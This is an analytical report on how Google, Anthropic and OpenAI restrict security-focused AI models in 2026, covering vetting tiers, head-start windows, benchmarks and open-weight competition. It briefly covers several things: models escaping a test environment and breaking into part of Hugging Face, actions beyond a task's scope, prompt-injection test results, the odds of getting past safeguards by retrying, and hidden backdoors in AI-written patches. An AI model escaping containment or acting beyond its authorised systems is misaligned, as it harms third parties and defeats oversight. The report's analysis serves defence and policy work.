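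However, Google's power to cut off governments that misuse the model is also a risk to governments that rely on it. According to ConductAtlas, Google's general terms allow it to suspend a customer when the law requires this or "at the request of governmental entities". The clause does not limit this to the customer's own government, so a European ministry could worry that Google, an American company, might suspend its access at the US government's request. Nothing suggests that this has happened to a Fairwind partner, and a ministry may be able to negotiate better terms. But the clause supports Hałas's objection better than his own examples do.

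Google's documentation partly addresses his fear that Google will gain a direct route into hospitals and state databases. CodeMender works on a local copy of a program's source code, which need not contain patient records. But the agent on Google's servers sends commands to a program on the customer's machine, which carries them out, and Google Cloud describes the sandbox around that program as optional. A careful customer would leave the sandbox on and keep the machine away from live systems.

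Hałas also asks who would notice if a model hid a government backdoor among hundreds of patches to open-source software. Anyone can inspect open-source patches, and CodeMender's users can have a developer approve each change. But reviewers miss flaws, especially when they have hundreds of patches to check. Shen and colleagues found that some patches passed every automatic check without fully fixing the cause of a flaw. Those mistakes were unintentional, and a deliberately hidden flaw would be harder to spot. There is no evidence that anyone has used Google's model to hide a backdoor.

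Switching models within CodeMender does little to reduce dependence on Google, because the alternatives in Google Cloud's September list are all Gemini models. Claude is available to vetted customers on Google's cloud, but a government using it there would still depend on Google's servers. An open-weight model, which anyone can download and run on their own machines, would give a government more independence. Flynn promises to work with leaders of the open-weight community on balancing open access with security, but he does not offer partners a version of 3.8 Flash Cyber that they can run themselves.

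A government that lost access to the model would suffer limited immediate damage. Patches it had already installed would keep working, and its staff could keep looking for flaws with other tools. The danger would be greater if the government had cut its own security team because the model did the work cheaply. Fewer people could then check the model's patches or take over if Google suspended the service.

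## The next model: Gemini 4 Carbon, October 2026

On 28 October 2026, eight weeks after releasing Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber, Google announced Gemini 4 Carbon, a stronger, general-purpose model that it restricted in a different way. In *Gemini 4 Carbon*, Google's chief AI architect, Kavukcuoglu (2026), called it the company's strongest model, with "state-of-the-art cybersecurity".

Google first gave Carbon to a small group of cyber defenders and planned to add more partners gradually through the Fairwind Program. Franzen's *Google unveils Gemini 4 Carbon, retaking the world's no. 1 spot* (2026) reports that everyone else would get it "as soon as possible", once Google had gathered feedback and worked on the safeguards. Google gave no date and said nothing about availability in the EU. *Gemini 4 Carbon* (2026), from the German news site KIberblick, reports that Google was also taking part in the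 US government's voluntary testing of new models before release.

### A head start of 13 days

Google opened Carbon to developers, businesses, scientists and consumers on 10 November, as Kavukcuoglu (2026) announced in *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available*. According to *Google rolls out Gemini 4 Carbon to AI Ultra subscribers* (Keverenge, 2026), consumers need Google's AI Ultra plan, which starts at $100 a month in the US.

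Defenders therefore had the model for at most 13 days before anyone with the right paid account could use it, and partners who joined partway through had less time. Google had released Gemini 4 Argon in much the same way earlier in October, with a head start of about 12 days.

Google's own teams get access to its models earlier than outside defenders do. KIberblick reports that Google's subsidiary Wiz used Argon on 19 August to find flaws in PHP, a programming language behind many websites. That was about six weeks before outside defenders began to receive Argon and 55 days before its general release. The Chrome team had also tested Carbon by the time Google announced it. This early access benefits Chrome's users, but a hospital or a power company gets only the shorter period given to outside defenders.

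It is unclear which safeguards Google changed between 28 October and 10 November. The safeguards it announced in October build on Argon's. They combine training, real-time defences against misuse, resistance to prompt injection and monitoring of the model's reasoning, according to *Google says Gemini 4 Carbon beats its predecessors* (Pogorelec, 2026). Google's safety report on Argon also covers monitoring after launch and enforcement against accounts, and lists the Fairwind Program as a safety measure.

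Enforcement against accounts matters because someone whose request fails can try again. Suppose each harmful request has an independent 10% chance of getting past the safeguards. By the formula given earlier for repeated calls, someone who tries ten times would succeed at least once 65% of the time. A company that notices the first few blocked requests and closes the account avoids most of that risk.

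Google reports that no attack in Gray Swan's prompt injection test succeeded against Carbon, while 0.7% succeeded against Argon. KIberblick rightly warns companies to keep their own protections, since a new attack may still work. Google also reports 26% fewer actions beyond the scope of the task. This matters in penetration testing, where the owner's permission covers only certain systems and a model that acts on other systems could break the law on its user's behalf.

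Google may have learned more about unnecessary refusals than about misuse from the first defenders' feedback. If those defenders had a version with looser safeguards, as Argon's first users did, Google could not tell from their work whether the public version would stop an attacker.

### What each arrangement protects

| | Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber | Gemini 4 Carbon |
|---|---|---|
| Type of model | Variant for security work | General-purpose model |
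| What Google held back | A variant with looser safeguards | The whole model |
| Newest related model on public sale that day | Standard 3.8 Flash, with the same core | Gemini 4 Argon |
| Public release | None announced | 10 November, after 13 days |

Flash Cyber gives defenders a model that refuses less of their work, and this advantage has no end date. It gave them no head start over attackers using standard 3.8 Flash, which came out the same day. The restriction protects against people using Google's model for tasks that the standard safeguards would block.

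Restricting access to Flash Cyber cannot protect against better models. Argon went on general sale six weeks later and scored much higher than Flash Cyber on CWE-Bench. Since then, the restriction has mainly served to limit who can use a model with looser safeguards.

With Carbon, defenders could search for flaws using a tool that attackers did not yet have. SiliconANGLE's *Google launches two Gemini 3.8 models with cutting-edge reasoning capabilities* (2026) had called the Fairwind Program an early-access initiative, which describes Carbon's release better than Flash Cyber's. But the advantage lasted only 13 days, until 10 November, and Constellation Research says patching a flaw takes 20 to 70 days.

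Suppose a telephone company received Carbon on the first day and found a serious flaw on 31 October. If patching took 20 days, the patch would be ready on 20 November, ten days after the public release. If it took 70 days, the patch would be ready on 9 January. To finish before the public release, the company would have to complete the whole process, including installation, in ten days. Carbon can help write a patch faster, but people still have to approve it and schedule the update.

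Defenders still have some protection after the public release, because the public model has safeguards. The delay is most useful while Google is least sure that those safeguards work. A longer delay would give defenders more time to patch, but it would also keep the model from the many smaller organisations outside the programme that have their own flaws to fix.

### Finding and exploiting flaws

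Google DeepMind published a comparison table that includes Carbon's scores on two outside tests of skills that attackers also need. SEC-bench Pro measures how well a model finds vulnerabilities in real software, and ExploitGym measures how well it determines whether vulnerabilities can be exploited. SEC-bench Pro is different from SEC-bench, the set of patching tasks that Shen and colleagues examined.

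| Model | SEC-bench Pro | ExploitGym |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 88.2% | 54.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 85.4% | 42.4% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 83.4% | 42.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | not given | 34.5% |

Google ran these tests without safeguards, according to Pogorelec, KIberblick and Constantin (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon tops AI rankings, and cyber defenders get it first*. All three rely on Google's account, so they count as one source, but Google has little reason to invent a detail that makes its scores less representative of the product it sells.

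The scores therefore measure what the model can do without safeguards, which is the right way to judge how dangerous a model would be if its safeguards failed. They are a poor guide to what the public can do with Carbon, because the public version should refuse much of the work in ExploitGym. Vetted defenders with looser safeguards should get results closer to the published scores.

It is unclear whether the competitors' models also ran without safeguards. If they ran with safeguards, refusals could explain part of Carbon's 12.4-point lead on ExploitGym. Refusals might also explain why the table has no score for Claude Opus 5.5, though its developer may not have published one.

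Carbon led GPT-6 Astra by only 2.8 points at finding flaws. This weakens the case for the delay, because an attacker who could already use Astra would have gained little from Carbon's ability to find them. The delay withheld a larger advantage in exploiting flaws, if Carbon's 12-point lead there is real.

Carbon's lead in finding flaws was also brief. By the end of November, Google DeepMind was listing SEC-bench Pro scores of 90.5% for its newer Gemini 4 Neon and 88.3% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol.

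### Whether Google still puts patching first

Between Argon and Carbon, the score on CWE-Bench, which measures patching, rose by only 3 points, compared with 12.8 on ExploitGym and 4.8 on SEC-bench Pro. Doshi and Popa wrote in September that patching came first, but they were describing 3.8 Flash Cyber, so Carbon's results do not contradict them.

Comparing gains in percentage points slightly exaggerates the difference, because a model that already scores 83% has less room to improve. The failure rate fell by 29% on SEC-bench Pro, 22% on ExploitGym and 9% on CWE-Bench, so patching improved least by either measure. Google has not published the ExploitGym score for 3.8 Flash Cyber that would show whether that model really was weaker at exploitation.

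Google's internal results focus more on patching. Carbon was more than twice as successful as Argon at writing secure code, and Chrome's engineers found it more than ten times better than another company's large model at producing high-quality fixes, according to Pogorelec. The equivalent figure for Flash Cyber was 2.6. A tenfold lead is hard to reconcile with CWE-Bench, where Carbon's nearest competitor was 3 points behind. As in September, refusals by the unnamed model could explain much of the tenfold gap.

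Better exploitation also helps defenders, because CodeMender writes a patch only after an exploit has confirmed the flaw. A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and a model's chances of finding, exploiting and patching each one equal its three test scores:

Argon: 100 × 0.834 × 0.420 × 0.680 ≈ 24 flaws patched

Carbon: 100 × 0.882 × 0.548 × 0.710 ≈ 34 flaws patched

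Most of the increase comes from exploitation. If the patching score alone had improved, the total would have risen only from 24 to 25. The real numbers would differ, because the three tests use different flaws and confirming a flaw often takes less than a full exploit. But exploitation had the lowest score of the three, and the weakest step limits the result in a process like CodeMender's.

An attacker needs only the first two steps. On the same assumptions, an attacker would get 35 usable flaws with Argon and 48 with Carbon, an increase of 38%, compared with 44% for the defender. Both sides would benefit about equally, so the outcome depends largely on the safeguards in the public version and how quickly defenders install patches.

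### The version for defenders and the offer to Japan

Defenders seem to have kept a separate version of Carbon after the public release. Telecompaper reported that Google offered Gemini 4 Carbon for Cyber to Japanese agencies, financial institutions and infrastructure operators in November. Ordinary Carbon went on sale to the public the same month, so early access would be of little use unless the cyber version were different.

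The cyber version most likely differs from the public one in having looser safeguards, as with 3.8 Flash Cyber. Google DeepMind's page for the Fairwind Program offers high-priority defenders "early access to advanced models" and some partners "exclusive access" to Gemini for cyber models. Carbon would fit both offers, since partners had early access to the general model and the cyber version remains exclusive. It is unclear what the cyber version permits that the public one does not.

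Google's offer to Japan is the clearest public case of the company giving a particular government access to a restricted security model. The offer does not specify the agencies, and it is not evidence that any of them has started using the model.

A Japanese ministry that accepted would get less of a head start over attackers than the first defenders had in October, because the public has Carbon too. It would still get a model that refuses less of its security work. The ministry might also care whether Google keeps its data. Google offers Fairwind partners zero data retention when they use the model directly as a managed service, according to KIberblick, compared with up to seven days for CodeMender customers in July. Without retained data, Google would have less evidence if it later suspected misuse.

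### Whether Google still offers 3.8 Flash Cyber

Google does not appear to have announced that it has withdrawn 3.8 Flash Cyber, but nothing clearly confirms that partners can still get it. In late November, Google DeepMind promoted "Gemini for cyber" on the Fairwind Program's page without naming a version. Its description of the product as offering "frontier-level performance in vulnerability detection, and automated patching" could apply to Flash Cyber, Carbon for Cyber or both.

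A general name lets Google change the model behind it without rewriting the programme's terms, much as it replaced 3.7 Flash with 3.8 Flash for public customers in October. A partner that signed up in September may therefore have a newer model by now. The page uses the plural "models" once, which suggests Google offers more than one, but the same sentence later uses "this model".

Cost is one good reason for Google to keep Flash Cyber. Carbon's introductory price of $10 per million output tokens doubled to $20 on 1 December, while standard 3.8 Flash stays at $3.75 until January. If the cyber versions cost the same as the standard ones, a partner could make five calls to Flash Cyber for the price of one call of the same length to Carbon. Flash Cyber may still be the better choice for routine checks, and the partner could save Carbon for flaws that Flash Cyber fails to patch.

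The case for keeping Flash Cyber is weaker if partners mostly need patches, because Carbon is much better at patching and extra attempts help less with patching than with finding flaws. An organisation applying now should ask its Google Cloud account team which model it would receive and whether Google could replace that model without notice. A replacement would mean that a security team that had tested the first model's patches on its own software had to repeat that work.

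## How Anthropic and OpenAI restrict comparable models

An organisation that cannot get Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber, or wants another model to check the same code, can apply to Anthropic or OpenAI. Both companies vet customers before loosening their safeguards on security work, as Google does. Unlike Google, both also let individuals apply.

### Anthropic: one model with two sets of safeguards

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November 2026. They share one underlying model, according to the company's announcement, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. Any paying customer can use Fable, but security teams have to apply for Mythos.

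When Fable's safeguards flag a security request, most Claude applications pass it to Claude Opus 4.8, an older and weaker model, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. Opus may still answer the request. The safeguards seem to make little difference to most scientific work, since Fable scored 74.6% on a test of research tasks and Mythos scored 75.3%. Anthropic gives only Mythos's scores on its two security tests, so it is unclear how much worse Fable does on them.

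Anthropic was much stricter at first. In April it gave Mythos Preview to a small group of organisations that secure critical software, through Project Glasswing. Anthropic said wider access would need very strong safeguards, which neither it nor, as far as it knew, any other developer had built. On 9 June it released Fable 5, a public model of the same class. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted that the release came less than three months after Anthropic had considered all existing safeguards insufficient.

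In October, Anthropic divided its vetting scheme into three tiers. All three now include Mythos 5.2 but differ in how far Anthropic loosens its safeguards. The details below come from Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026).

| Tier | Work it allows | Who may apply | Users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming vulnerabilities | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
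| Red Team Access | Authorised penetration testing, exploit development | Organisations | Up to 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized Access | Authorised testing of systems such as power grids and transfers between banks | Organisations | Up to 25 | None |

Individuals prove their identity with a passport or similar document and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations give their registration details and confirm that they have certain security controls, such as multi-factor authentication. For Red Team Access, a company's own testing team also needs evidence of its skill and of the company's security programme. A bug bounty scheme, which pays outsiders to report flaws, would count towards the evidence of a security programme if it has run for at least 12 months. Anthropic reviews every application for Specialized Access with the US government.

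Anthropic can look up an applicant's certificate in a public register, but for security controls it asks only for a formal assurance. A careless organisation could give an incorrect assurance in good faith.

### OpenAI: separate models and two tiers

OpenAI loosens the safeguards on its general models for approved customers and also makes separate models for security work. It began vetting security users in February 2026 with a pilot it announced in *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026). It then released GPT-5.4-Cyber in April, GPT-5.5-Cyber in May, GPT-5.6-Cyber in August and GPT-6 Cyber in November.

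In April, OpenAI planned to give thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams access to its cyber tools. It wanted to rely more on verifying users and less on limiting what its models could do. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) contrasted this approach with Anthropic's.

OpenAI split its scheme into two tiers in August. Software around an OpenAI model may block a security request, or the model may refuse it because of its training. The lower tier, Daybreak Blue, removed the software block for GPT-5.6 Sol. The higher tier, Daybreak Red, adds models that OpenAI trained to refuse less. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) gives the share of advanced security requests, such as requests to develop exploits, completed under each arrangement.

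| Model and access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, standard safeguards | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Blue made almost no difference in this test, but OpenAI chose requests that suit Red. OpenAI recommends Blue for work the test does not cover, such as malware analysis and code review.

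The test measures willingness to help, but a more willing model does not always perform better. GPT-5.6 Sol beat GPT-5.6-Cyber on a test of finding and reporting vulnerabilities and on the standard version of a difficult exploitation test. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Security Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber* reported that the cyber model did better on every task, which OpenAI's own results contradict. GPT-6 Cyber seems to be a larger improvement. *OpenAI debuts GPT-6 Cyber, touting better performance — and safety guardrails* (Johnson, 2026) reports OpenAI's claim that it outperforms the general model GPT-6 Astra on most security tasks, even when Astra does not refuse.

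GPT-6 Cyber is available to a limited number of Red customers, who need separate approval for it. OpenAI added further identity and account checks, and the model checks in with OpenAI more often when a user asks for high-risk work. OpenAI also trained it to stay within the systems a customer has authorised. Johnson recounts that in the summer, OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into part of Hugging Face. Vetting customers would not prevent an incident like that, because it does not depend on a customer's intentions.

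OpenAI will remove GPT-5.5-Cyber, which scored close to Google's model on CyberGym, from its API on 1 February 2027. Until then, only customers who already have approval can use it.

Blue has also become less useful as OpenAI has released new models. As of late November, according to OpenAI, Blue reduced refusals on GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Sol but not on the newer GPT-6.2 models, where customers need Red to get fewer refusals. OpenAI offered Red to individuals in August, but they can no longer apply for it. An independent researcher can therefore get looser safeguards on Anthropic's newest model but not on OpenAI's, whereas in April OpenAI was the more open of the two companies.

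### The three schemes compared

| | Google | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is restricted | Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber and Gemini 4 Carbon for Cyber | Mythos, and looser safeguards on recent Opus and Sonnet models | GPT-5.6-Cyber and GPT-6 Cyber, and looser safeguards on general models |
| Who may apply | Governments, infrastructure operators, technology platforms and other partners | Organisations that do security work, and individuals | Businesses, governments and individuals |
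| Do individuals qualify? | No published way to apply | Yes, for the lowest tier | Yes, for Blue only |
| Main checks | Security history, record of ethical work, secure individual logins | Identity, type of work, security controls; proof of skill for higher tiers | Identity, account security, intended use; separate approval for GPT-6 Cyber |
| What the public gets | General Gemini models with standard safeguards | Fable 5.2, with weaker models answering many security requests | General GPT models with standard safeguards |

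The hospital group from earlier has six security staff and 20 developers. Google would let only the security staff use its model. Anthropic recommends Defense Access for both security staff and developers who do security-related work, so all 26 might qualify. OpenAI's Blue tier would let the group analyse malicious software with fewer refusals, but only on older models.

If the hospital group pays an outside firm for its security, that firm can apply to Anthropic for approval to use the model for clients. The firm's own staff must run the model, and the hospitals may receive only the finished work. OpenAI says it has a separate programme that lets approved partners use its models in their services. It is unclear from Google's published rules whether an outside firm could use its model for clients.

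Vetted customers may have to accept closer monitoring in return. Anthropic requires them to let it keep their data to check for misuse, unless they have an exemption. OpenAI upset some Blue users in the autumn by telling them it would use data from personal accounts to improve its models, even if they had opted out. Fouad Matin, OpenAI's safety lead, later told Johnson that users could still opt out of training and that OpenAI would use the data only to prevent abuse.

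### The case for giving defenders a head start

All three companies give similar reasons for restricting access. They argue that attackers will eventually have models as good at finding flaws as today's best, and that if defenders get such models first, they can patch many of those flaws before attackers find them. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes Project Glasswing as giving defenders "a window of time to find and fix vulnerabilities". OpenAI wrote in August that this window was narrowing.

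According to OpenAI, an industry-wide open letter from August 2026 and *The Defender's Window*, an essay by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, both called for urgent, collective action across industry and government. Urgency is a good reason to get these tools to defenders quickly, but a weaker reason for strict vetting, which slows defenders down too. The case for vetting also depends on attackers being unable to get an equally good tool elsewhere, and on defenders using the time gained to install patches.

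Some evidence suggests that the models find flaws worth fixing. OpenAI told reporters that GPT-6 had found at least 81 new vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser and produced exploits for 948 in the Linux kernel. Johnson reports that the developers have since patched them. But these figures come from OpenAI's own work, and they do not show how much outside customers have patched or whether attackers would have found the same flaws.

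### How long the head start lasts

A company can control access only to its own models. Once an open-weight model is equally capable, an attacker can download and run it without anyone's approval. Vetting can therefore give defenders a head start that lasts, at most, until open-weight models catch up.

In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported that the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored about as well in cybersecurity as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, had found a gap of four to seven months that summer, down from six to ten through most of 2025 (*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*). The two groups used different tests, so the October figure does not mean that the gap had widened.

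The table shows how many days defenders could spend finding a flaw and still patch it before the head start ended. It uses the patching time given earlier, 20 to 70 days, and counts a month as 30 days.

| Head start | If a patch takes 20 days | If a patch takes 70 days |
|---|---|---|
| 13 days, as with Gemini 4 Carbon | None | None |
| 4 months | 100 days | 50 days |
| 6 months | 160 days | 110 days |
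| 7 months | 190 days | 140 days |

A six-month gap is therefore long enough to help even an organisation that patches slowly, but only if it has access from the start. By Epoch's estimate, open-weight models would have matched April's leading models in October or November. So a hospital that got Mythos in October, six months after Project Glasswing began, would have had little or none of the head start left.

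The head start can also end sooner. After Fable 5 came out in June, Anthropic's restriction protected defenders only as far as Fable's safeguards worked. Competitors can also shorten the head start. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that OpenAI delayed its model Astra in August after it reached critical hacking abilities in safety testing. By late November, customers without special approval could use Astra with standard safeguards.

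Risky Business' *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* argued that open-weight models had already settled the debate over Mythos. The newsletter was responding to a warning from the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States. It took this warning to mean that the agencies believed nobody could limit powerful offensive capabilities to well-meaning users any longer.

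That is probably right in the long run, but a delay still has some value. Each new generation of closed models opens another gap over open-weight models, and a flaw that defenders patch during the delay stays patched. The argument is strongest against restrictions that continue after open-weight models have caught up, because vetting then mostly inconveniences defenders, since a determined attacker can use another model.

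Open-weight models also tend to refuse less. GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3, refused none of the offensive security tasks in an evaluation by the non-profit SaferAI, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, found that GLM-5.2 was about as capable in cybersecurity as Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. Attackers could use all of GLM-5.2's cybersecurity abilities, while better closed models were still refusing requests from many defenders.

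### AI-assisted attacks in autumn 2026

On 24 November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI. Attackers had combined automated tools with cheap open models or with illegally resold access to closed models. The attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, but not new in kind. The NCSC said good security practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks it had seen, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026).

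Vetting has limits, since no check by Google, Anthropic or OpenAI could have stopped the attacks that used open models. But the resold access was to closed models, which companies control, so it is a reason for stricter checks. Individual logins, hardware keys and limits on the number of users make access harder to pass on.

The NCSC saw mostly familiar attacks, whereas the best models are meant to find previously unknown flaws, so its findings do not show that restricting those models failed. The restrictions may have kept the most capable tools away from attackers, or attackers may not have needed them because so many organisations were still open to simpler methods; either would fit the findings.

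### Small organisations and independent researchers

Critics object that vetting favours large, established organisations. OpenAI considers an applicant's "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem", which a large software company can show more easily than a small water utility. Researchers working alone cannot apply for the higher tier at either Anthropic or OpenAI.

Mistakes are also harder on individuals, who have no account manager. In August, OpenAI allowed no retries or appeals after a failed verification. It also removed Blue access from some individuals because of an error in its process, then apologised and invited them to reapply. Anthropic lets rejected applicants try again after seven days.

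The companies have responded partly by widening access. Anthropic's lowest tier is open to volunteers who maintain open-source software, a group that Google's rules suit badly. Some small testing firms can qualify for its middle tier with a single recent credit for discovering a published vulnerability. Anthropic has also set up a $35 million fund for securing open-source software.

In *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders*, OpenAI committed $1 billion to subsidised access, training and technical support for essential services. The following week, it promised every verified government entity Blue access at half price. Subsidies solve only part of the problem. Axios' *OpenAI launches plan to protect critical infrastructure from AI cyberattacks* (2026) notes that operators of critical infrastructure have long lacked staff and time as well as money. A town utility without a security team still needs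 someone to run the model and install the patches.

The NCSC's finding may matter more to such a utility than any access scheme. If ordinary good practice would stop nearly all the attacks, the utility should install updates promptly and secure its logins before applying for Mythos.

### Companies decide whom to protect

A second objection is that three unelected private companies decide which hospitals, banks and governments get the best defensive tools first. States also risk depending on a supplier that can withdraw access, as Hałas argued about Google.

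An October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) listed reasons Anthropic might refuse an applicant, including the laws where an organisation operates and the risk that someone could force it to hand over access. It also said Anthropic was more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. The updated page no longer has that list, although Anthropic may still apply the same criteria.

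The US government's role in Specialized Access addresses one version of the objection, since a public authority now shares in the decision. But it strengthens another version, because a European company that tests power grids would need a review involving a foreign government before using the model for its most sensitive work.

The companies can reply that if these models are too dangerous to release without safeguards, someone has to decide who gets access. Giving everyone full access at once would give attackers the same tools as defenders, although it would avoid favouritism. Fixed rules are better than either company discretion or open access. OpenAI's promise to approve every verified government entity for Blue leaves it little discretion to favour some over others, and public criteria with a right of appeal would do the same for private applicants.

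### Patches that arrive too late

The head start helps only defenders who can get patches onto people's machines, because finding flaws doesn't protect anyone if the fixes are still waiting for approval months later.

Publishing a fix can temporarily increase the danger. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had produced working exploits for Firefox vulnerabilities whose fixes were public but had not yet reached users. The exploits covered six Firefox releases and cost roughly $1,000 per release. The model was open-weight, so no vetting scheme could have prevented this.

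Software makers can reduce this risk by shortening the time between publishing a fix and delivering it. That is easiest for products such as browsers, which usually update themselves. It is much harder for hospital equipment, where staff may have to test an update and take a machine out of use to install it. A hospital that needs 70 days to test and install an update remains exposed during that time, even if the manufacturer fixed the flaw months before any attacker knew about it.
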